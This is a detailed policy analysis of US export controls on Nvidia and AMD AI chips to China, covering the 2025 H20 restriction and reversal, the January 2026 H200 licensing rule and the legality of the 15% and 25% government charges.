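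The new line was a real obstacle to training. A laboratory would need almost seven H20s, costing about $80,000 in total, to match the peak arithmetic speed of one H100, and would have to house, power and connect them all. ITIF (2025), a think tank critical of the controls, called the H20's specifications comparable to the H100's. That is fair for memory and links between chips, but badly wrong for arithmetic speed.

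BIS designed the test to restrict chips for training. It introduced the new thresholds under a heading about ensuring that the entry covered "ICs [integrated circuits] for AI training", and its account of the danger centred on training advanced models with military uses. Measuring a chip's arithmetic performance was sensible for that purpose. But the military uses BIS listed, such as target recognition and faster battlefield decisions, also require running the model after training, and the rule still allowed China to buy the H20, which is very good at that work.

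### Why the H20 stayed on sale

The Biden administration knew about this gap and left it open. In January 2025, Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that high-level officials had discussed restricting the H20 for more than half a year and that the idea had also been recommended under Biden, according to Arab News' *Trump officials discussing tightening curbs on Nvidia’s China sales, sources say*. That would mean the discussion began by mid-2024, around when the H20 became widely available.

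The decision appears to have rested with Raimondo. *Trump team seeks to toughen Biden's chip controls over China* (Hawkins, Koc and Leonard, 2025) cites several people who said that some officials on Biden's National Security Council wanted to restrict Nvidia's China chips before leaving office, but that she declined to pursue it. That fits her department's position in the 2023 dispute. In December 2024 she said publicly that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand".

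Kendler, the former BIS official, has since defended the record, telling The Wire China that drawing the line was "a fraught process" and that officials had worked with information that kept changing. Former Biden officials told the same publication that they would eventually have banned the H20. A Trump administration official replied that the new administration had put a licence requirement on a chip its predecessor had left uncontrolled.

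The Trump official is right about the sequence, since the licence requirement came in April 2025. No one can know whether the Biden administration would have done the same with more time. But lack of time is a weak explanation for the delay, because BIS issued major chip rules in both December 2024 and January 2025, and Nvidia could still sell the H20 freely after both.

Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, has defended the line as a way to gain time. In a June 2026 interview, The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, he said that officials never expected a huge gap between the US and China but wanted to keep it as big as they could. He argued that a control no longer serves a purpose once China can make something as good. That argument supports revising the thresholds as Chinese chips improve, but it doesn't settle whether the H20 belonged below the line in 2024, when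 Chinese cloud companies still preferred it to Huawei's chip.

### The last Biden rules

On 2 December 2024 BIS extended its country-wide controls to high-bandwidth memory, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes. Chinese companies that design their own accelerators need this memory, so the rule restricted a component of chips that might replace Nvidia's. BIS controlled the memory as a separate product, but a Chinese customer could still buy an H20 with 96 GB of it already attached.

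In the final week of Biden's term, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered the rest of the world. Officials feared that China was obtaining chips through countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and limited the computing power each could receive. ITIF counted 120 countries facing a cap, including Israel, India and Singapore. For most countries, sellers only had to notify the government of shipments equivalent to up to 1,700 accelerators, and companies that proved their projects secure could obtain many more.

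Supporters and critics disagreed mainly about how the caps would affect American sales. Estevez said the caps were meant to make large purchases subject to conditions on physical security, cybersecurity and remote access, and that vetted companies could still have bought more chips than they needed. Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass". Michael Horowitz, a Defense Department official who worked on the rule, acknowledged that selling chips more widely makes them more likely to reach China, but that tighter limits may leave markets for Chinese companies to fill.

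In February 2025, some Trump officials wanted to make the rule stricter by lowering its 1,700-accelerator threshold, according to Hawkins and colleagues. By May the opposite view had won. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, wrote that the rule "must go", arguing that preventing diversion to China should not block legitimate sales elsewhere. Five days later, just before the caps were due to apply on 15 May, the Commerce Department announced that it was abandoning the rule. BIS stopped enforcing it but did not formally repeal it, as Estevez told The Wire China in June 2026.

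## Why was the H20 blocked and then released in 2025?

A month before it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration restricted the H20, which Biden's officials had left on sale. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia it now needed a licence to export the chip to China or any other country under a US arms embargo, or to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent there. The same day, news broke that the White House had put the plan on hold. Officials had been preparing the restriction for months, according to two people with knowledge of the plan cited in OPB's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's H20 chip crackdown* (2025). They said the White House changed course after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club.

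Any hold was short. On 14 April the government told Nvidia that the requirement would apply for "the indefinite future", and Nvidia informed investors the next day in its *Form 8-K* (2025). It expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and supplies it had committed to buy, but the final charge was $4.5 billion. AMD faced the same requirement for its MI308 and warned in its *Form 8-K* (2025) of charges of up to about $800 million. It took a charge of roughly that amount in the second quarter, according to its August results (AMD (2025)).

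### How a letter moved the line

In April, BIS restricted the H20 through an "is informed" letter rather than a published rule, as it had with the A100 and H100 in August 2022. The thresholds in ECCN 3A090 did not change, and the H20 still fell below all of them. An exporter who checked the chip against the published regulations that May would have concluded that it could go to China without a licence.

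The letter added a second test for Nvidia's chips, based on bandwidth. According to the company's filing, it covered the H20 and "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". A new Nvidia chip therefore needs a licence if it matches the H20 on either kind of bandwidth, regardless of its arithmetic score. If the letter had named only the H20, Nvidia could have sold a slightly altered version under another name. The L20, which Nvidia also made for China, has less than a quarter of the H20's memory bandwidth and presumably was not covered. The filing gives no formula for the "combination", so outsiders can't tell how the test treats a chip that is slightly slower on both counts.

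The H20 block partly undid the October 2023 decision to drop link speed from the main test, and it made memory bandwidth a criterion for accelerators for the first time.

The letter also made the later release easy. In July the government only had to start approving licence applications, without withdrawing a rule or changing a threshold. Because the licence requirement remained in force, the government could also ask for something in return for its approval, which it could not do when the H20 needed no licence.

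### The reason given in April

The government told Nvidia that the requirement addressed the risk that a buyer would use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one. Nellis and Freifeld's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* also connected the concern to the H20's fast links. This makes technical sense because fast links let an operator combine thousands of H20s into a powerful machine, even though each chip is slow at arithmetic.

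Exporters already needed a licence to supply chips for large Chinese supercomputers, but that rule depends on how the buyer uses the chips. A licence requirement on the chip itself lets BIS ask about that use before the sale. There was some evidence that the older rule had not been enough. In a July letter, included in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote that the internet company Tencent had trained large AI systems on H20 clusters that met the legal definition of a supercomputer.

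The same committee had published a report on DeepSeek in April, shortly before the restriction, describing the H20 as instrumental in the company's reasoning model, R1. The committee drew attention to this timing, and the report may have contributed to the decision, but NPR reported that the plan was already months old.

### The July reversal

On 14 July Nvidia announced on its blog that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again and that the US government had assured it that it would receive licences. Two officials explained the decision on television the next day.

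Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States did not sell China its best, second-best or third-best chips: "I think fourth best is where we've come out." He wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build, while selling enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software written for them (Rabello, *Lutnick*, 2025). According to *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025), David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said the United States should take market share from Huawei and called the H20 a "deprecated chip", a software term for something that still works but that its makers advise people to stop using.

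Neither argument addresses the concern behind the April restriction, which was that thousands of H20s could be linked into a supercomputer. The H20's memory and chip-to-chip links had not changed by July, and "fourth best" describes only a single chip.

Trade talks with Beijing better explain the timing. In the same interview, Lutnick said the renewed sales were linked to an agreement on rare-earth magnets, according to Newsio's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick says China is only getting Nvidia's 4th best AI* (2025), a repost of a CNBC report. China dominates the supply of these magnets, which are used in motors and weapons. This account is hard to reconcile with his other argument, that selling H20s serves America's interest by keeping Chinese developers dependent on its technology, because officials who traded the sales for magnets presumably thought they were giving something up. Both motives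 may have played a part, but the argument for keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia's software applied equally in April, when the government stopped the sales.

Observers disagreed about whether there was a policy behind the reversal. The research firm Rhodium Group, in *Back to the Future*, interpreted it as a deliberate return to the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected in 2022. Some officials who spoke to The Wire China saw a policy vacuum. They said that the National Security Council had lost much of its technical staff and that export controls at the Commerce Department had become secondary to trade negotiations. "Imagine trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists," one former official said. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, similarly complained to Fortune (2025) that nobody in the White House was now leading on the issue.

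The sequence of events fits the second account better: a reported hold, a restriction on the same day, an "indefinite" extension and a reversal three months later. Still, Lutnick and Sacks set out a recognisable policy in July, whatever its origins. Rhodium called the decision a sharp break from Biden-era controls. The reasoning was a sharp break, but the H20 was under tighter control after its release than when Biden left office, because his officials had let Nvidia sell it without a licence.

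### The 15% payment

On 11 August, Trump told a White House news conference that he had asked for 20% of the revenue from H20 sales to China in exchange for the licences, and that Huang had negotiated him down to 15% (Ruwitch, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip*). He said he had told Huang that the country should get something in return for the release. Nvidia would not confirm the figure, saying only that it follows the rules the government sets for its participation in world markets.

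AMD's part was less clear. Associated Press' *'We negotiated a little deal'* (2025) reported that both companies had agreed to pay and that Trump had confirmed it, but Ruwitch noted that Trump had not mentioned AMD at the news conference. The next day Trump's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the Commerce Department was still working out the details and the government might make similar deals with other companies (The National, 2025).

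Trump was already saying he might next allow sales to China of a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for which he would want 30% to 50% of the revenue. He described it as "an unenhanced version of the big one", according to Capital Brief's *Trump opens door to selling downgraded Nvidia Blackwell chip to China*.

The H20 arrangement may have been less firm than the word "agreement" suggests. On 27 August, Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told analysts that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15%, but that the government had published no regulation requiring it (Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025)). Nine months later there was still no such regulation, and Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) described the expected share as "15% or more". The legal basis was unclear from the start, and the same problem arose later with the H200.

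### Was the H20 obsolete?

At the August news conference, Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and said Huawei had a chip that did the same thing. Officials made three different claims about the H20 that summer: that it was old, that it was far behind Nvidia's best, and that China already had something like it.

The first is wrong, because the H20 went on sale after the H100 and had been available in quantity for little more than a year when Trump spoke. It was slow because Nvidia had deliberately weakened it, not because a better chip had superseded it. In September 2025, according to Nvidia's 2026 quarterly report, China's competition regulator preliminarily found that the company had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products.

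A customer outside China also still found the H20 worth buying. In the quarter to July 2025, it bought about $650 million worth, although it was free to buy faster chips. Those were scarce, and the customer may have got a good price on the H20 because Nvidia had already written down some of its stock. Nvidia also reported rising shipments of the H100 and H200 that quarter, so other buyers still wanted chips of the same generation.

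The second claim is true of processing power. The B300, which Nvidia began shipping in volume that summer, has nearly 24 times the H20's TPP. Lutnick's ranking is also correct on this measure, with the B300 first, the B200 second, and the H100 and H200, which share a processor, third. But the April letter was about memory and the links between chips, and on those measures the H20 matched or beat the H100, which BIS still barred under a presumption of denial.

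Whether China already had an equivalent depends on the task and on the number of chips. Fortune wrote that Huawei's Ascend chips compared favourably with the ones Nvidia sold in China. Moolenaar wrote that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Chinese firms were mass-producing, above all in high-bandwidth memory. Both can be right, since Huawei's Ascend 910B is better at arithmetic and the H20 has better memory. Unlike Trump, Moolenaar also required that the Chinese chips be available "at a relevant scale". This condition matters because a good chip that Huawei can make only in small numbers doesn't replace a large order from Nvidia.

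Moolenaar and Lutnick reached different conclusions about the H20, but both measured the line from China's chips rather than from Nvidia's best. Lutnick wanted to sell chips one step ahead of what China could build. Moolenaar proposed a "floating technical benchmark" just above China's existing capability, which would rise as Chinese chips improved and would let American companies keep some of the Chinese market. They disagreed about how far the H20 stood above what Chinese manufacturers could supply. Lutnick's description of the H20 as "fourth best" doesn't settle that question, because it ranks the chip only against American products.

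### The objections and the replies

Twenty former officials and policy specialists asked Lutnick on 28 July to restore the ban. The signatories included Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Diana Banks Thompson, a Pentagon official under Obama, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA's chip sales to China* (2025). Former Biden officials were in a weaker position to object because they had left the H20 on sale.

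The letter, published as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions* (2025), disputes the claim about the chip's age. It calls the H20 "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities, not an outdated AI chip", and argues that it runs trained models better than the H100 does. By then the leading laboratories were improving their models by having them reason longer when answering, so the signatories thought a chip that was good at this work should be treated like the H100. Their claim that the H20 is better is fair for long chains of reasoning, but not for every workload.

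They also argued that every H20 uses components and factory capacity that could go to chips for American developers, and cited reported Chinese orders worth $16 billion. That was a serious objection to making more H20s while Nvidia could not meet demand for Blackwell. It was a weaker objection to selling the H20s Nvidia had already built and written down, because those no longer took factory time from Blackwell.

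The signatories expected the Chinese military to use both the chips and the models that ran on them, even if the buyers were civilian companies. They also feared that the reversal would make allies and rivals doubt American resolve on other controls. Two senior House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to Lutnick the same day to object to using export controls as leverage in trade talks (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Committee Ranking Member Meeks and Krishnamoorthi to Trump Administration* (2025)).

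Huang answered that a ban would not keep China from developing AI. "The question is not whether China will have AI, it already does," he had told analysts in May, according to an AP report reposted in Value the Markets' *How Nvidia's chips became central to the U.S.-China trade war*. He argued that American security was better served if Chinese developers built on American technology, and that denying them Nvidia's chips would push the Chinese chip industry to catch up (Newsio, *Trump says he asked for 20% cut from Nvidia*, 2025). Sacks defended the decision on similar grounds, saying that H20 sales would deprive Huawei of business (Bloomberg, *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs*, 2025).

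These replies are about the long-term contest between chipmakers, while the former officials were mostly worried about what China could do with the chips in the next year or two. The two arguments can both be right, in which case the question is which effect is larger. Huang also had an obvious commercial interest in the answer.

### What Nvidia sold afterwards

In the quarter to 27 April 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s before the restriction and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth (Nvidia, 2025). It expected to lose another $8 billion in sales over the next three months, according to the AP report. The later release led to almost no sales.

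| Nvidia's quarter ending | H20 sales | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion | All before the 9 April notice |
| July 2025 | None to China; about $650 million elsewhere | Government begins reviewing licences in late July |
| October 2025 | About $50 million | Some Chinese customers have licences |
| January 2026 | About $10 million | The remainder of the year's licensed sales |

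Nvidia (2025) reported the July figures on 27 August. On the call that day, Kress said that some Chinese customers had received licences in recent weeks but that Nvidia had not yet shipped anything under them. She thought the company could sell $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the next quarter if "geopolitical issues" eased. It sold about $50 million worth, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Posts Record Q3 on Blackwell Ultra, Eyes Strong Q4*.

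The large orders never came. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China, according to VectorShift's summary of its November call, and Beijing was by then discouraging purchases. In its annual report, Nvidia put total H20 revenue under the August licences at about $60 million (*Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*). The January figure in the table is approximate because it is that total minus the October quarter's revenue.

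At the roughly $12,000 price reported at launch, $60 million would buy about 5,000 H20s. A 15% share of that $60 million would give the government $9 million.

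## What does the January 2026 rule allow?

Four months after disclosing the 15% arrangement for the H20, Trump offered China a much faster chip in return for a larger share of the revenue. On 8 December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China (Fortune, 2025). Until then, the H20 had been the most advanced AI chip that American companies could legally sell there, according to a Reuters report carried by WDEZ.

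Trump wrote on social media that the government's share would be "$25%", and a White House official confirmed that he meant 25%, according to ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*. The post excluded Blackwell and Rubin chips and said the same approach would apply to AMD and Intel. Trump did not say how many H200s China could buy.

A year later, two House committees questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, under oath. He said that Huang decided in December 2025 to seek licences for the H200 because he believed the chip could help Nvidia compete with Huawei in China (Evans, 2026, *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales*). Huang met Trump at the White House on 3 December, five days before the announcement. Teter also testified that the administration wanted more money for the Treasury from these sales.

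The regulations changed only with BIS's rule of 15 January 2026, five weeks after the post. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, argued that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". This is the sliding scale again, since the H200 was as capable as ever but Nvidia's American customers had moved on to Blackwell.

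### The two ceilings

The rule left the thresholds in ECCN 3A090 alone. The H200 still needs a licence for China, because its total processing performance (TPP) is more than three times the 4,800 at which the upper tier begins. BIS changed how officials judge the application. They now review it case by case if the chip is below both of these ceilings:

TPP < 21,000

total DRAM bandwidth < 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s)

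The bandwidth figure covers all of a chip's working memory (DRAM), both high-bandwidth memory and any memory chips elsewhere on the board. It excludes memory that the processor reaches through its links to other chips only if the maker counts that traffic as interconnect bandwidth, so a maker can't leave any of a chip's memory traffic out of both figures.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both ceilings? |
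|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |
| Half a B200 (illustration) | about 18,000 | about 4,000 | Yes |
| Half a B300 (illustration) | about 28,000 | about 4,000 | No, TPP too high |

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) places the limits roughly at the level of the H200 and the MI325X, AMD's competing chip. The MI325X is much closer to the limits, at about half a percent below the TPP ceiling and 8% below the bandwidth ceiling, while the H200 is about 25% below each. A TPP ceiling at the rounder figure of 20,000 would have excluded the MI325X, so BIS probably chose 21,000 to include it. A ceiling of 16,000 would have been enough to include the H200, which dominated the public debate.

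That leaves room for a chip with up to a third more arithmetic speed than the H200. The obvious candidate is the reduced Blackwell that Trump suggested in August 2025. He gave no specifications, but a full Blackwell accelerator joins two processor dies in one package, so Nvidia could make a weaker one by using a single die. Half a B200 would fall within the ceilings, but half a B300 would not (see the last two rows of the table). A chip within the ceilings must still meet the rule's later requirements, and one designed for China would probably fail one of them.

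BIS did not limit the speed of a chip's links to other chips. That speed determined which chips passed in 2022, and it helped trigger the H20 restriction in April 2025. Exporters must report it, along with memory capacity and peak power consumption, so officials can consider it when reviewing an application.

### What the exporter has to certify

An exporter who wants case-by-case review must either certify in the application that a list of conditions is met or promise to do so before the chips leave. Otherwise, BIS reviews the application under a presumption of denial. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the relevant parts of these certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

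According to its summary, the rule covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published it. The amended regulations do not repeat that cut-off date. They require the exporter to state how many units it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States, and to explain any change in the chip's specifications since launch. A chip launched in 2027, for example, would be outside the policy according to the summary but might qualify under the regulations.

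**No delay to American orders.** The exporter must show that the United States has enough supply. It must not fill a Chinese order if doing so would delay any existing or new order from an American customer for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. For example, Nvidia would breach this condition if shipping H200s to China delayed a Blackwell order in Texas, even if it had plenty of H200s.

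The exporter must also certify that the Chinese order will not divert factory capacity anywhere in the world from making similar or more advanced chips for American users. Whether H200 production does this is disputed. In CSIS's *Export Controls*, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell argues that it does not displace Rubin, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Rubin using a newer process, with different packaging and memory. Dong (2026) argues in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that the H200 competes with both Rubin and Blackwell for the same TSMC production lines. Howell's account is more detailed and more convincing on Rubin, but it omits Blackwell, which TSMC makes with a process from the same family as the H200's and which was still Nvidia's main product when the rule came out.

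This is also hard for a company to promise, since capacity that Nvidia gives up might go to Apple or AMD, whose plans Nvidia does not know. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns clients about the compliance burden and the risk of making such certifications.

**The 50% cap.** Exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The rule's introduction expresses this in units and its binding text in total TPP, but for a single product the two give the same answer. Suppose Nvidia has shipped one million H200s for American use:

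1,000,000 × 15,832 ≈ 15.8 billion TPP shipped in the United States

half of 15.8 billion ≈ 7.9 billion TPP allowed to China

7.9 billion ÷ 15,832 ≈ 500,000 H200s

If 300,000 had already gone to China, a new application could cover 200,000 more.

The count of American shipments runs from the day the product first went on sale to the day of the application. The cap can therefore rise but never fall, even after American customers stop buying the chip. This favours older products that sold well in the United States. The H200 had been on the US market for more than a year when the rule appeared.

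The cap limits exports to half of a chip's American sales, so it would block a chip that Nvidia designs for China and doesn't sell in the United States. To export single-die Blackwells under this policy, Nvidia would first have to sell two of them in the United States for every one it sent to China. The cap would also block the H20 if BIS applied these conditions to it, but the H20 is below the thresholds of ECCN 3A090 and needs a licence only because of the April 2025 letter. Between 2022 and 2025 Nvidia responded to each new rule by designing a chip just under the line, and the cap removes most of the incentive to do that again.

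**Customer screening.** The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and that no party on certain US restricted lists is involved in the deal. Those parties must not get remote access to the chips either. The exporter also sends BIS descriptions of the buyer's "know your customer" procedures (its checks on who its own customers are) and the site's physical security.

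Many of the likely buyers are cloud companies, which rent out computing power over a network. The exporter has to give BIS a list of the intended remote customers that are located in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. For a Chinese cloud company, the list could include most of its customers.

Cloud companies also may not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips (the numbers the model learned in training) to any user not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a company such as Alibaba, which runs a cloud and publishes models for anyone to download, from releasing a model it had trained on licensed H200s. BIS does not discuss that case in the rule.

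**Testing in a US laboratory.** Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must check every shipment, though it can test only a sample of its own choosing. The laboratory must also have its headquarters there, be free of Chinese control and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It confirms that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than the application states. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, for any reason, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it finds another.

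The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release says the test verifies the product's "performance and security", but the rule gives the laboratory no security task. The test can catch a maker that ships chips that are faster than it declared. Nvidia has little reason to do that with the H200, a standard product whose specifications are public. The requirement that the chips come to the United States matters far more for the 25% charge than for the test.

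### How Chinese buyers commented on the terms

The published conditions are a minimum. BIS can add others to a licence, and customers were involved in drafting some of these. Around early 2026 Kessler sent Teter proposed national security conditions for H200 sales, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Teter shared them with Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, and combined their edits into one position. At Kessler's request, he presented it on a call with several US agencies.

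The committee's Republican majority summarised this as Chinese military companies helping to write US security conditions. In its account, the majority did not specify which edits the government accepted. An agency has a practical reason to ask whether buyers will accept its conditions, because there will be no sales if they all refuse. But these buyers were commenting on checks meant to restrain them, and Teter's testimony suggests they pushed for looser ones. According to Evans, Teter was asked about a reported proposal to apply some screening only to purchases of $1 billion or more. He said he could not recall the final threshold, and that detailed checks on smaller users could lead cloud companies to reject the terms.

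Enforcement after delivery also looks weak. The rule sets no schedule for inspections in China. Teter could not remember whether the licences required any follow-up checks, and said he had initiated none. Most of the screening conditions therefore depend on what Chinese buyers tell Nvidia and what Nvidia tells BIS.

### What still faces a presumption of denial

The rule opens only one route, an export from the United States to a user located in China or Macau. Several nearby cases keep the old policy:

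- chips at or above either ceiling, such as the B200;
- shipments to China from a third country, including Taiwan, where TSMC makes the H200;
- transfers of the chips from one owner to another inside China;
- shipments to other countries under a US arms embargo;
- shipments to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent at sites outside China.

Under the last of these, Alibaba can get case-by-case review for H200s at a data centre in Hangzhou but faces a presumption of denial for the same chips at a data centre in Malaysia, where American officials would presumably find it easier to check on them. BIS does not explain the difference. In effect, a Chinese company that wants to own H200s has to put them in China.

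Because the new policy restricts shipments from third countries, Nvidia can't send an H200 the few hundred miles from Taiwan straight to Shanghai, and the chip has to cross the Pacific twice instead.

### How the government takes its 25%

Trump imposed the 25% duty separately from the rule, which does not mention it. He did so by proclamation on 14 January 2026, the day before the rule took effect. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) applies the duty to imports of certain chips and of products containing them, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president adjust imports that threaten national security.

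The duty applies to chips within either of two narrow bands:

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip inside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| First band | more than 14,000, less than 17,500 | more than 4,500, less than 5,000 | H200 |
| Second band | more than 20,800, less than 21,100 | more than 5,800, less than 6,200 | MI325X |

These bands fit the two products so closely that the effect is almost the same as naming them in the proclamation. The duty doesn't apply to chips above, below or between the bands, so the H20 is exempt, and half a B200 would be too.

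The proclamation exempts almost every use inside the United States: large data centres, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer and industrial products, the public sector, and anything else the commerce secretary thinks will strengthen the domestic supply chain. The duty therefore falls mainly on chips that are imported and then re-exported. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, Nvidia brings it to the United States for the test the export rule requires, and the import triggers the duty. The duty on an H200 with a declared value of $20,000, for example, would be $5,000.

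The proclamation rules out drawback, the refund of duty that importers can often claim when they re-export goods. Importers also commonly avoid duty by keeping goods in a foreign trade zone, which customs law treats as outside the country's customs territory. That option seems to be closed too, because the export rule requires the laboratory to test the chips within "the customs territory of the United States".

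The base of the charge also differs from what Trump announced. In August he asked for a share of Nvidia's revenue, and in December he did not say what the 25% would be a share of. The duty is a percentage of the chip's value when it enters the United States, which may differ from the price the Chinese customer pays. Howell points out that the extra cost has a side effect consistent with the rule's other aims, since it gives Nvidia a reason to serve American customers first.

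### Is the charge legal?

Critics of both revenue arrangements rely mainly on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, bars the government from charging a fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence. The Constitution's Export Clause reads, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State."

The fee ban was the more obvious obstacle to the 15% deal, since Trump had said publicly that he wanted the money in return for the licences. Officials may have tried to keep the payment separate from the licences on paper. Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) cites a BIS official who said the licences did not include the payment as a condition. The Export Clause was a weaker objection to the deal because, as CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* observes, many of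 the chips went to China from Taiwan, not from an American state.

Nvidia agreed with the critics. Teter testified that he had told the administration the company would not pay, because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing", according to Gooding (2026), in *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*. He cited the fee ban and the Constitution. Nvidia did ship a few H20s, but "we didn't pay any 15 percent", he said, so the government never collected the share that Trump had described as a negotiated agreement. Gregory Meeks, one of the Democrats who had objected to the H20 decision in July 2025, was still raising the issue in December 2026. "They were trying to do something illegal," he said in *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* (Shilov, 2026).

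The 25% tariff answers Teter's objection that nothing in law required a payment, because customs officers collect it under a published proclamation. BIS charges nothing for the licence. Dong, a lawyer at an advocacy group for safe technology, considers this separation of duty and licence "formal, not functional", because paying the duty is the price of using the licensing route. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, finds the question open in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). It notes that the phrase "in connection with" is broad enough to cover a payment imposed under another law, but that there appear to be no court decisions on the provision.

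Moving the payment to the border created a new legal weakness. H200s bound for China now leave from the United States, so the geographical defence that protected the H20 deal from the Export Clause no longer applies. The government can reply that it is taxing the import, not the export, but courts have disregarded such labels before. The Supreme Court struck down taxes on bills of lading for exported goods and on marine insurance for export shipments because they burdened exporting itself. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* cites a 1998 case in which the Court also rejected a charge on cargo leaving US ports that Congress had called a "user fee". A true user fee pays for a government service and roughly matches its cost, so a flat percentage of a chip's value doesn't qualify.

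A general tax that happens to fall on exporters is allowed, so the tariff's exemptions are important. If the duty falls only on chips going to China, it looks like a tax on exporting them. Its defenders can argue that it might also apply to some chips imported for domestic use, and that chips made in the United States could go to China duty-free. The first argument has some support because the proclamation counts a site as a data centre only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. An established company importing H200s for a smaller site might therefore owe the duty unless another exemption applied. But White & Case thinks the tariff is unlikely to apply to chips that stay in the country, and the commerce secretary can exempt any that the listed exemptions don't cover.

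It is also uncertain whether Section 232 permits a tariff of this kind. The Supreme Court accepted import licence fees under the section in 1976. In February 2026, when it held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not let Trump impose tariffs, it contrasted that law with Section 232, which does authorise duties. Neither decision involved goods that enter the country only because the government requires it. The Commerce Department's findings concern American dependence on foreign chips, and taxing H200s on their way to China does little to reduce it. Trump also announced the 25% two weeks before the department sent him the report that justifies the tariff, which does not help the government's case. Supporters answer that the duty encourages companies to make chips for export in the United States, and that courts have traditionally given presidents some latitude under this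 law.

Together, the objections to the tariff look substantial. The one based on the Export Clause seems the hardest to answer, because the government requires the import that it taxes. But the objections may never matter in practice, since a court will hear the case only from someone the charge has injured. Nvidia and AMD have little reason to sue, because the government could refuse the licences if they won.

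Dong argues that many others could bring a case, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies, AI developers that compete with the Chinese buyers, and American customers whose orders arrive late. Dong reasons that Trump would not have allowed the sales without the payment, so any harm from the sales can be traced to the payment. But if a court struck down only the payment, the government might leave the licences in place, and Nvidia's rivals would then face the same competition at a lower price. States that tax Nvidia's profits avoid this problem, because their complaint would be about the payment itself, which reduces the income they can tax.

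The Congressional Research Service was less confident than Dong that anyone had the right to sue. It identified one related case, which two Nvidia shareholders had filed in Delaware in January 2026. The shareholders cited the ban on licence fees but asked the court only for access to the company's records.

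## Which chips were licensed, and how many reached China?

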